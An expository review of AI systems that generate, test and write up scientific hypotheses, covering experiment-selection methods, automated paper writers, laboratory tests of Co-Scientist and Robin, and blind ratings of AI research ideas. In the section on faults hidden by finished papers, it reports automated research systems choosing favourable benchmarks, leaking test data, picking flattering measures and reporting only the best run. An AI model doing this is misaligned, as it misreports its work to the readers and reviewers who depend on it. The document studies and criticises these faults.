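A small language model first proposes possible mechanisms, which the system groups into families. The system keeps sampling until the mix of families stabilizes. A larger model then picks a main hypothesis and some alternatives, and suggests experiments for which their predictions might differ. If the system has little confidence in the main hypothesis, it runs the experiment for which the predictions differ most. If it is already confident, it picks an experiment to refine details, such as the value of a constant.

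After each experiment, the system fits the candidates to all the data so far. It also refits them to random resamples of the data and lowers the confidence assigned to any mechanism that changes a lot between resamples. It adds the results to a memory that the language models receive in the next round.

Here is an invented example with an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up the reaction of another substance, its substrate. One hypothesis is that the reaction gets faster as the chemist adds substrate and then levels off, because the enzyme has no more free capacity. The other is that too much substrate also blocks the enzyme, so the rate peaks and then falls. With *S* for the concentration of substrate, the two hypotheses are

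saturation: rate = 10*S* / (2 + *S*)

blocking: rate = 10*S* / (2 + *S* + *S*²/50)

| Concentration of substrate | Rate if saturation is right | Rate if blocking is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.31 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

At a concentration of 1, both hypotheses predict nearly the same rate. A measurement of 3.3 would fit both, and a careless researcher could report it as support for either one. At a concentration of 50, one predicts about twice the rate of the other, so a single rough measurement would probably be enough to distinguish them.

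The system can find that second experiment only because both hypotheses relate a rate to a concentration, and the chemist can set the concentration and measure the rate. If the second hypothesis had been "the enzyme struggles under heavy load", nobody could have calculated what it predicts at a concentration of 50, or even said whether 50 counts as heavy, so there would have been no clear way to tell where the two hypotheses disagree.

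A system that selects experiments in this way therefore needs an operational definition of every variable, which helps both efficiency and interpretability. But the variables don't have to mean anything to a person, so the rule would also work for dimension 217. Nor does the rule require an explanation of why the variables are related.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a probability for each competing mechanism and picks the experiments that should give the most information about them. Many hypothesis generators don't choose experiments this way. The paper contrasts its system with Robin, a biomedical system that takes its experiments from the literature and, like Co-Scientist, relies on a language model to judge hypotheses.

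### Results in simulated laboratories

*LLM-AutoSciLab* reports tests of its system on three benchmarks. NewtonBench contains altered versions of physical laws, so a model can't simply recall the answer. The system is given the relevant variables from the start. ActiveSciBench-Chem has 57 simulated enzyme reactions with seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. Only some of the inputs affect each reaction, and the system has to find out which. In ActiveSciBench-GRN, the system turns simulated genes up or down to work out which ones activate or repress which others.

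The scores below are the percentage of tasks in which a method recovered the right form of the law or the complete gene network.

| Benchmark | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| ActiveSciBench-Chem | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| ActiveSciBench-GRN | 31.1% | 6.7% |

PySR is a program that searches for formulas to fit a fixed set of data. On NewtonBench, it predicted the numbers almost perfectly in 75% of tasks but found the right law in only 24%, so in at least half of the tasks its formula predicted well but got the mechanism wrong. In one example, it added a sine wave that had no counterpart in the real law. A scientist would understand every symbol in that formula and still come away with a false idea of the physics.

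LLM-AutoSciLab's lead in chemistry is small and uneven. On the easy reactions, it found 56% of the laws, while Bayesian experimental design, an older approach that chooses informative experiments but considers only a fixed set of possible models, found 78%. On the hard ones, LLM-AutoSciLab found 43% and Bayesian design found none. Language models without LLM-AutoSciLab's rule for selecting experiments scored zero overall, because they tended to use textbook formulas without checking which inputs mattered.

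It is less clear how many experiments the method saves. The headline figure is that other methods need two to five times as many, but the detailed results conflict. In one analysis of the gene networks, the second-best method does not match this one even with five times as many experiments. In another, a method called GIES needs only 1.3 times as many.

All of this happened in simulators, and the main results come from measurements without noise. With moderate noise, the system recovered far fewer complete gene networks. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) moves closer to real conditions by using "twins" of real laboratories, which aim to return realistic readings for any experiment an agent designs.

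The main language model in these tests was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer models choose experiments much better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, to separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

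TasteVal measures the kind of efficiency that matters to a laboratory with a backlog of experiments, although AI experiments are unusually quick and easy to repeat. Its efficiency score doesn't measure whether a colleague could follow the model's reasons for choosing one experiment over another.

### Theories written as programs

Psychology is a convenient field for automating the whole cycle, because software can recruit participants online and no one has to handle chemicals or cells. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system called AutoCog that does this. Its agents, which by default all run on the same Gemini model, repeat four steps:

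1. One agent designs an experiment on which two rival theories predict different behavior, and another proposes a statistic that should reveal the difference.
2. The system collects responses, either from people or from simulated participants.
3. It compares the responses with what each theory predicted, and an agent diagnoses where the theories failed.
4. Another agent revises or replaces the weaker theory.

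Each theory is a Python program that takes the available choices as input and returns the probability of each response. The agent writing the program must specify exactly what the inputs are and how they are processed, or it won't run.

In the experiments, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. Psychologists already had competing theories of how people make such choices. In Take-the-Best, people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one of the products. In Tallying, they count the experts on each side. In Weighted-Additive, they count the experts on each side but give more weight to the more reliable ones.

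Jagadish and colleagues first checked whether AutoCog could find a theory that they had hidden from it. They simulated participants who followed one of the three theories and gave the system the other two as starting points. After five cycles, the error in predicting choices had fallen from 0.066 for the starting theories to 0.013 for the final pair, and to 0.0025 for the better of the two. (Outside a simulation, of course, nobody can pick the better one by comparing it with the truth.)

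An LLM judge also rated the mechanisms' similarity to the true one, at 0.70 out of 1 on average. This fell to 0.53 with very noisy participants. As with the physics formulas, predicting behavior was easier than finding the process behind it.

The three theories are well known, so the model could have reproduced them from its training data. Jagadish and colleagues therefore also simulated participants with odd habits, such as switching back and forth between the two options or always repeating the last choice. AutoCog recovered these too. It needed 20 cycles instead of five to get close to stranger strategies, such as going against the majority of the experts.

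It then ran ten online studies with 250 people in total. Over five cycles, the error of its best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. One of its two final theories is that people use the stated reliability of each expert but distort it:

weight of an expert = (reliability)^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) differs between people, and three rival theories are special cases of the same model with different values of γ. Suppose one expert with a reliability of 0.9 prefers product A and two experts with a reliability of 0.7 each prefer product B. With γ = 0, every expert has a weight of 1, and B wins by two to one, as in Tallying. With γ = 1, the weights equal the reliabilities, and B wins by 1.4 to 0.9, as in Weighted-Additive. With γ = 10, the best expert has a weight of about 0.35 and the other two have about 0.06 between them, so A wins, as in Take-the-Best.

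AutoCog also generated the hypothesis that the same increase in a rating matters less to people when the rating is already high. Jagadish and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, and new participants behaved as predicted.

These theories have all four properties that people call interpretability: a psychologist can read them, every variable has a definition, the program is itself a proposed mechanism, and the system keeps a record of every theory it tried. Research aimed at automation has therefore produced some of the clearest machine-generated hypotheses so far. But people did the hardest part by choosing the task, the range of possible experiments and the inputs, so they, not AutoCog, identified the reliability of experts as worth measuring.

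### From experiment to finished paper

Some systems go on to write the paper. The best-known is the AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its first version started from a code template, such as a script for training a small language model, then came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a manuscript. The second version needed only a broad topic. According to Scientific American, the system discards ideas that are not novel before it plans any experiments.

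The company submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and the workshop accepted one. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the workshop's standards were much lower than the main conference's and that about 70% of all submissions got through the first round, so one success in three was below the workshop's average. The acceptance was still a milestone, because not long before, no program could have written an acceptable paper.

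Undark (2026) reports that double-blind reviewers later accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, though people had contributed to them to varying degrees. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a newer system that uses coding agents and checks the work against a rubric at each stage. Ha writes that fully autonomous research agents still have a narrow range of ideas and tend to pursue small, immediate improvements. An artificial life conference accepted a paper from his system, which in that case worked as an assistant to human researchers.

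The results have since become much stronger, at least on problems with a score to beat. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, gave their system 107 research problems from recent AI papers, and it improved on the best human result in 86 of them, by 25% on average. They also audited the papers the system wrote and found that the code reproduced the reported numbers, the described methods matched the code, and none of the 1,814 references was invented.

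Two automated reviewers rated *ScientistTwo*'s papers above the average for accepted papers at leading conferences. ScholarPeer gave them an average of 7.5 out of 10, and the other reviewer gave 5.7. The ScholarPeer score is weaker evidence than it seems, because *ScientistTwo* also uses ScholarPeer during writing and stops its simulated peer review early once the score reaches 8.

These problems came with a measure of success. A system asked to make a speech recognizer more accurate doesn't need to work out what "accuracy" means. Its paper will usually give a reason why the new method works better, but an audit can confirm that the code matches the method described without confirming that reason.

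*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes an extended version of Google's Co-Scientist that takes part in experiments and writes papers as well as proposing hypotheses. It adapted recipes for growing three single-layer semiconductors to a particular laboratory's equipment, and all three grew on the first attempt. It also predicted how engineered *E. coli* bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements.

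Another experiment was less conclusive. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials, in a partly automated reactor. The product had layers and shared important features with the intended material, but Schmidgall writes that only further experiments can confirm its atomic structure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a system can follow the protocol, take a valid measurement and draw a consistent conclusion, and still overlook another explanation or ask the wrong question.

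The same version of Co-Scientist designed a medical question-answering AI system that beat six leading models on two sets of health questions. Physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer saw less of a difference. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news digest, reports that their ratings gave the new system a statistically significant advantage over the underlying Gemini model in only one of nine categories, a lower risk of harmful answers.

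Google recruited 30 experts, who wrote 450 reviews of the papers in a double-blind study. Schmidgall reports that the system's "reliability modules" reduced invented content and plagiarism and made the research safer. One module compares the numbers in a paper with the logs of the code that produced them, and removes claims that don't match. According to TechFeed, the rate of invented content was 4%, while earlier studies had found 80% to 100% in other systems.

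This check makes a paper much easier to trust, since readers can trace each number to a run of the code. It is less useful for judging the hypothesis, because the numbers would still match the logs if the code measured the wrong thing, such as counting exclamation marks to measure "engagement".

Expert reviewers could cover this gap if they were asked about it. In the evaluation for *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-written papers and 15 human ones for novelty, coherence, coverage, clarity and reproducibility. Clarity meant precise and concise writing, and reproducibility meant enough detail about the method. A paper that didn't explain how it measured its variables should lose points for reproducibility, but none of the five scores covers whether those measurements capture what the hypothesis is about.

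### Faults that a finished paper hides

Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This effort may be wasted if they check only the manuscript.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers. A system may choose benchmarks that suit its method. It may let information from the test data leak into training, which makes the results look better than they are. It may use the wrong measure of success, or run many versions of an experiment and report only the best. They used controlled experiments to isolate each fault and found several, of varying severity.

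The systems that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested are now old, and the audits of ScientistTwo show that developers can catch some of these problems. But readers can't easily detect them, because a paper that reports the best of 20 runs can look exactly like one that reports the only run. Luo and colleagues found that reviewers who had the code and logs detected such problems far better than those who saw only the paper, and they recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit both the code and the logs.

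Two of the four faults, the choice of benchmark and the choice of measure, are about operationalization. Suppose a system predicts that its method makes a model "more robust", tries five measures of robustness and writes up the one that improved. The paper will define robustness precisely, and the hypothesis will be clear to a reader. But the reader would need the logs to find out that the system chose the definition after seeing the results.

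## Laboratory tests of AI-generated hypotheses

Readers can check a paper against its code and logs, but only an experiment can show whether a drug stops leukemia cells from growing. Biologists have tested hypotheses from several AI systems in such experiments. Some of the most detailed published results are for Google's Co-Scientist. They come from its older Gemini 2.0 version, so current systems may do better.

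Most of these hypotheses combine a prediction, such as "this drug will stop these cells from growing", with a mechanism, such as "because it blocks a protein they need". The experiments mostly tested the predictions. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses as largely straightforward claims that "this drug will work for that".

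### Leukemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They showed its 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who picked five to test on leukemia cell lines grown in the laboratory. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

The oncologists chose the drugs by their proposed mechanisms. They preferred drugs that act on several pathways at once, especially pathways involved in inflammation, metabolism and cell growth. They also considered how each drug might affect the bone marrow around the cancer and the cancer's resistance to treatment. They could do this only because each candidate came with a rationale they could understand. Yet in a separate evaluation, Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rate Co-Scientist's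 answers for novelty and impact, but not for how clear the rationale was.

The three successes out of five are therefore a joint result of the system and the oncologists. The sample is also very small, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. There was no comparison group, which matters because many drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish at high enough doses.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) used such a comparison to audit Kosmos, another AI scientist. The paper compared three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology with simple null models, which show how well randomly chosen genes would have done. One hypothesis held up well, one remained uncertain and one was false. The equivalent for leukemia would be to run the same tests on a few dozen randomly chosen approved drugs.

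In every AML line except one, binimetinib halved growth at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar (nM). It took much more to do the same to TK6, the non-leukemic control line. However, an earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib alone did little for patients whose leukemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, because it might change how their cancer responds to chemotherapy. Testing the drug alone on cell lines confirms that it is very potent but doesn't show whether this strategy would work.

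Gottweis and colleagues then set the system a harder task. Without giving it expert feedback, they asked for candidates that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no preclinical evidence. Experts selected the top three (nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide), but only KIRA6 clearly worked.

The test may have been harder for the other two. Gottweis and colleagues report that both had little effect on MOLM-13, the cell line least sensitive to KIRA6.

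### How selective KIRA6 was

The IC₅₀ of a drug is the concentration that halves growth, so a lower number means that the cells are more sensitive.

| Cell line | IC₅₀ of KIRA6 | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | 4.8 times less sensitive |
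| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times less sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues highlight the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control, which they consider a potential therapeutic window, a range of doses that harms the cancer much more than healthy cells. For KG-1a this is reasonable. On the simplest dose-response curve,

fraction inhibited = concentration / (concentration + IC₅₀)

a concentration of 50 nM would inhibit KG-1a by 83% and the control by 22%. But halving the growth of MOLM-13 takes 1,750 nM, which would inhibit the control by 91%. At any dose, KIRA6 would harm the control cells more than it harmed MOLM-13 or HL-60.

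Whether the hypothesis succeeded therefore depends on how narrow it was. KIRA6 inhibits all four AML cell lines at some dose. If the hypothesis also requires that the dose spare other cells, it holds for KG-1a, barely holds for NOMO-1 and fails for the other two lines.

Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best on primitive, stem-like leukemia cells such as KG-1a. They formed this new hypothesis after seeing the results. To test it, a laboratory would have to define "primitive", for example by the markers on a cell's surface, and then predict which of a new set of cell lines will respond.

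Repurposing approved drugs is appealing partly because they have a known safety record, which KIRA6 lacks because it is a research compound. Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel because researchers had already explored KIRA6's target, a protein called IRE1α, in AML.

### What counts as synergy

Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations that might be synergistic, meaning that the drugs work better together than their separate effects would suggest. Gottweis and colleagues tested seven of these combinations. They found mostly synergy in MOLM-13, and a mixture of synergy and antagonism (drugs working less well together than expected) in KG-1a.

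The result depends on what effect you expect. If one drug alone inhibits a fraction *a* of growth and another inhibits *b*, the Bliss model assumes that they act independently and expects

*a* + *b* − *ab*

Suppose the two drugs produce 40% and 50% inhibition on their own. The expected inhibition from the combination is 70% under the Bliss model, but only 50%, the effect of the better drug, under the "highest single agent" model. A combination that produces 60% inhibition is then antagonistic under the first model and synergistic under the second. Gottweis and colleagues used both models for one of the triple combinations and a third measure for a pair of drugs. Although the word is familiar to oncologists, a hypothesis that two drugs are "synergistic" is incomplete unless it specifies the model.

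### A working drug and a correct mechanism

A positive result may reveal little about a drug's mechanism, as the two statins among the first five drugs show. Cerivastatin and pravastatin both block the same enzyme, which cells need to make cholesterol. If blocking this enzyme harms leukemia cells, you might expect both drugs to work, but only cerivastatin did.

This doesn't refute the mechanism, because pravastatin gets into most cells less easily than cerivastatin. A biologist could test the mechanism by giving the cells mevalonate, the substance that the blocked enzyme normally makes. If the cells recover, cerivastatin was probably harming them by blocking the enzyme, and if they don't, it has some other effect.

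The same problem affects KIRA6. Its proposed mechanism is that it blocks IRE1α, which helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. But KIRA6 also blocks KIT, a growth receptor found on many leukemia cells. Call these mechanisms *M*₁ and *M*₂, and call the experimental result *E*. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after the experiment:

P(*M*₁ | *E*) / P(*M*₂ | *E*) = [P(*M*₁) / P(*M*₂)] × [P(*E* | *M*₁) / P(*E* | *M*₂)]

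Suppose a biologist initially thinks IRE1α is twice as likely as KIT to be the explanation, and KIRA6 then inhibits KG-1a cells. This is good evidence that the drug works, but if the result was equally likely under both mechanisms, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them are still two to one.

Now suppose the biologist deletes the gene for IRE1α from cells that can survive without it, and tries KIRA6 again. If the drug acts through IRE1α, it should lose most of its effect. Say the chance of this is 90% under *M*₁ and 10% under *M*₂. If the effect disappears, the odds rise to 18 to one in favor of IRE1α. If it remains, they fall to about two to nine. (All these probabilities are invented.)

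The next step depends on which mechanism is right. A chemist who attributes the effect to IRE1α would look for a drug that blocks it more precisely, but that drug would fail if KIT was responsible.

### Liver fibrosis

A study of liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver, examined mechanisms in more depth. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which change gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. Gary Peltz, who led the work at Stanford, told Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the team used a single prompt that specified the topic and the experimental method.

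Co-Scientist proposed HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1 as targets, which are proteins that help control which genes are active. The team tested drugs against them in organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. The team triggered scarring with the signaling molecule TGFβ and measured it by the glow of a fluorescent label in collagen-producing cells.

Drugs for two of the three targets prevented fibrosis without poisoning the cells: vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, and all three BRD4 inhibitors. The inhibitor of the third target, DNMT1, did not reduce fibrosis and was toxic.

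For comparison, Peltz chose two other epigenomic targets after reviewing the literature, and the drugs for both failed. Two of the AI's three targets worked, which is encouraging, but five targets are very little data. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the five, both would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time.

The idea's novelty is also debatable. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. According to Dolan, Peltz searched a database with over 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis and found only two that directly investigated vorinostat for it. Co-Scientist's contribution was to pick out a promising lead that had received almost no attention, which is useful in a literature of that size.

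The organoids contain no immune cells, which are important in liver disease. The team also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, but most patients need a drug that reverses it. Peltz told Dolan that his laboratory was collecting data on established fibrosis.

Co-Scientist had also suggested experiments to investigate the mechanism, including mapping which parts of the DNA are accessible. TGFβ changed the accessibility scores of 636 genes. The table shows how much each of five anti-fibrotic drugs reduced the number of changes.

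| Target of the drug | Proposed as epigenomic? | Reduction in changes |
|---|---|---|
| TGFβ receptor | No | 100% |
| p38 | No | 94% |
| HDACs (vorinostat) | Yes | 91% |
| GSK3β | No | 84% |
| BRD4 | Yes | 43% |

Guan and colleagues conclude that epigenomic changes play an important role in the disease and probably account for much of the effect of the two AI-recommended drug types. The results fit this conclusion, but they are also consistent with the changes being an effect of the disease rather than a cause. All five drugs reduced the number of scar-forming cells, which have their own pattern of accessible DNA, so a drug that prevented these cells from forming for any reason would also remove most of the changes. This may be why drugs that don't target the epigenome did as well as vorinostat, and why the BRD4 inhibitor could block fibrosis while leaving more than half of the changes in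 place.

One of Co-Scientist's hypotheses was that scarring is caused by the removal of acetyl groups, which are small chemical tags, near the genes that turn cells into scar-forming cells. This hypothesis is specific enough for a better test. A biologist could remove the tags at only those genes while vorinostat is present. If the scarring returns, the hypothesis is probably right.

In another case, the hypothesis was a mechanism. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes how researchers in Edinburgh asked Co-Scientist why resmetirom, a drug for a common liver disease, helps only some eligible patients. The system proposed that NLRP3, an immune protein that helps trigger inflammation, was the link between inflammation and metabolism. The announcement reports that later experiments verified this but doesn't describe them. Finding high NLRP3 activity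 in patients who don't respond would support a much weaker claim than finding that blocking NLRP3 made the drug work.

### How bacterial DNA borrows tails

Co-Scientist's best-known success was on a question that a laboratory had already answered. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria, often of a single species. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can make their own heads but not tails. Biologists had found identical cf-PICIs in many species but did not know how they got there.

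José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out that the heads leave the cell without tails and attach to loose tails from various phages outside. The tail then determines which species they can enter. The team kept this finding secret while applying for a patent. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, they gave Co-Scientist only their research question and their paper's introduction and reference list.

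The system returned five hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest-ranked one was that the heads can use tails from many different phages. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check whether someone had got into his computer.

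The main objection is that most of the answer was already known. A 2023 paper by the same team, which the system was given, reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. Biologists also knew that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect. If these elements use phage tails and occur in many species, it is easy to infer that they take different tails.

In *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Penadés described the system's work so far as "connecting the dots" rather than thinking of something completely new. But he said his own team hadn't made the connection for years because they assumed, like other phage biologists, that whatever leaves an infected cell already has its tail. When their cf-PICIs failed to spread, they blamed the receiving bacteria and tried one strain after another.

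Other language models given the same input also failed to find the answer, and Penadés recalled that at least one failed even after finding the team's newly published preprint. So the step was harder than it looks in hindsight, at least for models from early 2025.

The answer was also incomplete. Penadés called it "just the final picture" because it included the use of different tails, but not that the heads leave the cell without tails or that the parts meet outside it. When the team asked how this could work, given how phage particles form, he found the reply useless. However, the system did suggest looking at two proteins, the adapter and the connector. The team already knew that these proteins control which tails fit.

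Penadés said all five hypotheses were easy to test. One was that the heads attach to bacteria directly, but the team's experiments without tails ruled this out. Another was that the elements spread by conjugation, the transfer of DNA between bacteria in direct contact. Neither Penadés nor Costa, an expert on conjugation, had thought of this, and they have begun to test it.

The team spent much of its decade of work on experiments, which the system did not do. Headlines nonetheless compared that decade with the system's two days. Costa guessed that if the team had already had the hypothesis, perhaps 50% of its experiments would have failed instead of 90%, saving six months to a year.

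As a second test, the team asked Co-Scientist why plasmids, small rings of DNA that move between bacteria, so rarely have the short added sequence that would let them travel inside phages. The team's unpublished answer was that moving too much harms a plasmid. Co-Scientist's hypotheses were based on the view, found in most of the literature, that plasmids are selfish elements that always benefit from spreading. Penadés found the hypotheses well thought out but wrong.

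The experts studying the tails were hindered by an assumption so familiar that they hardly noticed it, and which the system did not make. In the plasmid case, however, the system adopted a mistaken assumption that was widespread in the published papers. One success and one failure are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that a scientist should ask which assumptions a hypothesis takes from the literature, which is easier if the system states them.

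### Robin and the aging eye

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposes experiments and analyzes the resulting data. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both from early 2025. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Robin proposed increasing phagocytosis, the process by which a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris from the light-sensing cells. Its drug candidates included ripasudil, an eye drop for glaucoma, and KL001, a compound that acts on the body clock. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis in cultured cells. Any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

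People disagree about how obvious this idea was. According to Nature Asia, nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. But the drug is a ROCK inhibitor, and researchers had already studied other ROCK inhibitors for diseases of the retina. The idea is new as a pairing of drug and disease, but much less new as a kind of treatment. The same is true of KIRA6 for leukemia. An automated search for earlier papers on the exact drug and disease would rate both ideas as new.

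Robin then suggested an experiment to find out how the treatment works. The experiment measured which genes became more active in cells treated with a ROCK inhibitor. One was ABCA1, the gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. This result provided a possible new drug target and the start of an explanation for the treatment's effect.

But the result has at least three possible explanations. More pumps might help the cells clear debris. Cells that take in more debris might need more pumps to get rid of the extra fat. Or the drug might increase both separately. The pump is a good drug target only if the first explanation is right. To check, a biologist could block ABCA1 and see whether ripasudil still increases phagocytosis.

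## Ratings by experts and by language models

An expert can rate dozens of hypotheses in the time it takes a laboratory to test one. Most comparisons of hypothesis generators therefore rely on ratings from scientists or LLM judges. These ratings cover only the criteria raters are given, so the choice of criteria matters as much as the scores.

### Human and AI ideas, rated blind

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models, to write one idea each, and 79 to review ideas. Some did both, so 104 people took part.

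Every idea was a plan for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as bias, coding or factual accuracy. These plans are longer than most generated hypotheses, but each implies the hypothesis that the new method will beat existing ones on some measure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. One group of 49 AI ideas came from the top of this ranking. For a second group, Si picked the best of the model's ideas himself.

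Reviewers did not know where an idea came from. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The form asked for five scores from 1 to 10, with a written reason for each. These are the averages over 298 reviews:

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas that Si picked |
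|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Novelty was the only measure on which both groups of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas in all three statistical tests that Si and colleagues ran. But the human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

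No criterion covered whether the variables were clear or the idea included a mechanism. The closest was feasibility, which barely correlated with the overall score (0.10, compared with 0.85 for excitement and 0.73 for novelty). A high overall score therefore meant that reviewers found an idea exciting, but was little indication of whether anyone could carry it out.

Reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked how often the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and which were among the worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers about language models at a major conference agreed 72% of the time.

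### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

An idea's rating is partly a prediction of what will happen when someone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked these predictions in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who did not know the source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiment but not the core method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

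The new form kept the scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality. The effectiveness score now referred to actual results. The form also had a score for soundness, which covered whether the experiments used suitable data and measures.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
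| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four criteria. The AI ideas finished with lower ratings on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

The main reason for the drop seems to be that the first reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote of an AI idea that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", it would make a solid paper. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method worked, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first group had almost entirely overlooked.

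Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for a small project. One reviewer was impressed by a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about it. This happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving those six out did not change the result, so such changes explain only a small part of the drop.

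The changes researchers made while carrying out the ideas show problems with operationalization. They changed how to measure the outcome 13 times for the AI ideas and five times for the human ones, though some of these changes only added measures. One AI idea was a method for reducing stereotypes, but its main measure was factual accuracy, which the researcher replaced with the rate of biased answers. Another AI idea required data that did not exist. Such faults are easy to miss when reading a proposal but become clear when someone has to run the experiment.

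The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because trying an idea doesn't change what other people have published. Papers published between the two reviews probably don't explain it, since the human ideas faced the same delay and their novelty score didn't fall. Part of the AI proposals' original advantage probably came from how they were written.

Luck may account for some of the drop in effectiveness. The AI's lead in expected effectiveness was only about 0.4 points, and not significant, among all the ideas in the first study, but it was 1.2 points among the 43 that researchers tried. The AI ideas in this sample may have had generous first reviewers, in which case their scores would have fallen anyway. This doesn't apply to novelty, where the lead was about the same in both sets.

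Scores before and after the work were almost unrelated. For AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for overall quality and −0.32 for excitement. There were too few ideas, and the ratings were too noisy, to rule out a modest relationship, but there is no evidence here that the first reviewers could pick out the ideas that would succeed.

Both studies used a model from 2024, so they are better evidence about ratings than about what current models can do. A team that selects hypotheses by expert ratings alone may mostly be selecting for how promising they sound. Where a short pilot experiment is cheap to run, it would be a better filter and would also show whether the variables are measurable.

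### Authors rate answers to their own questions

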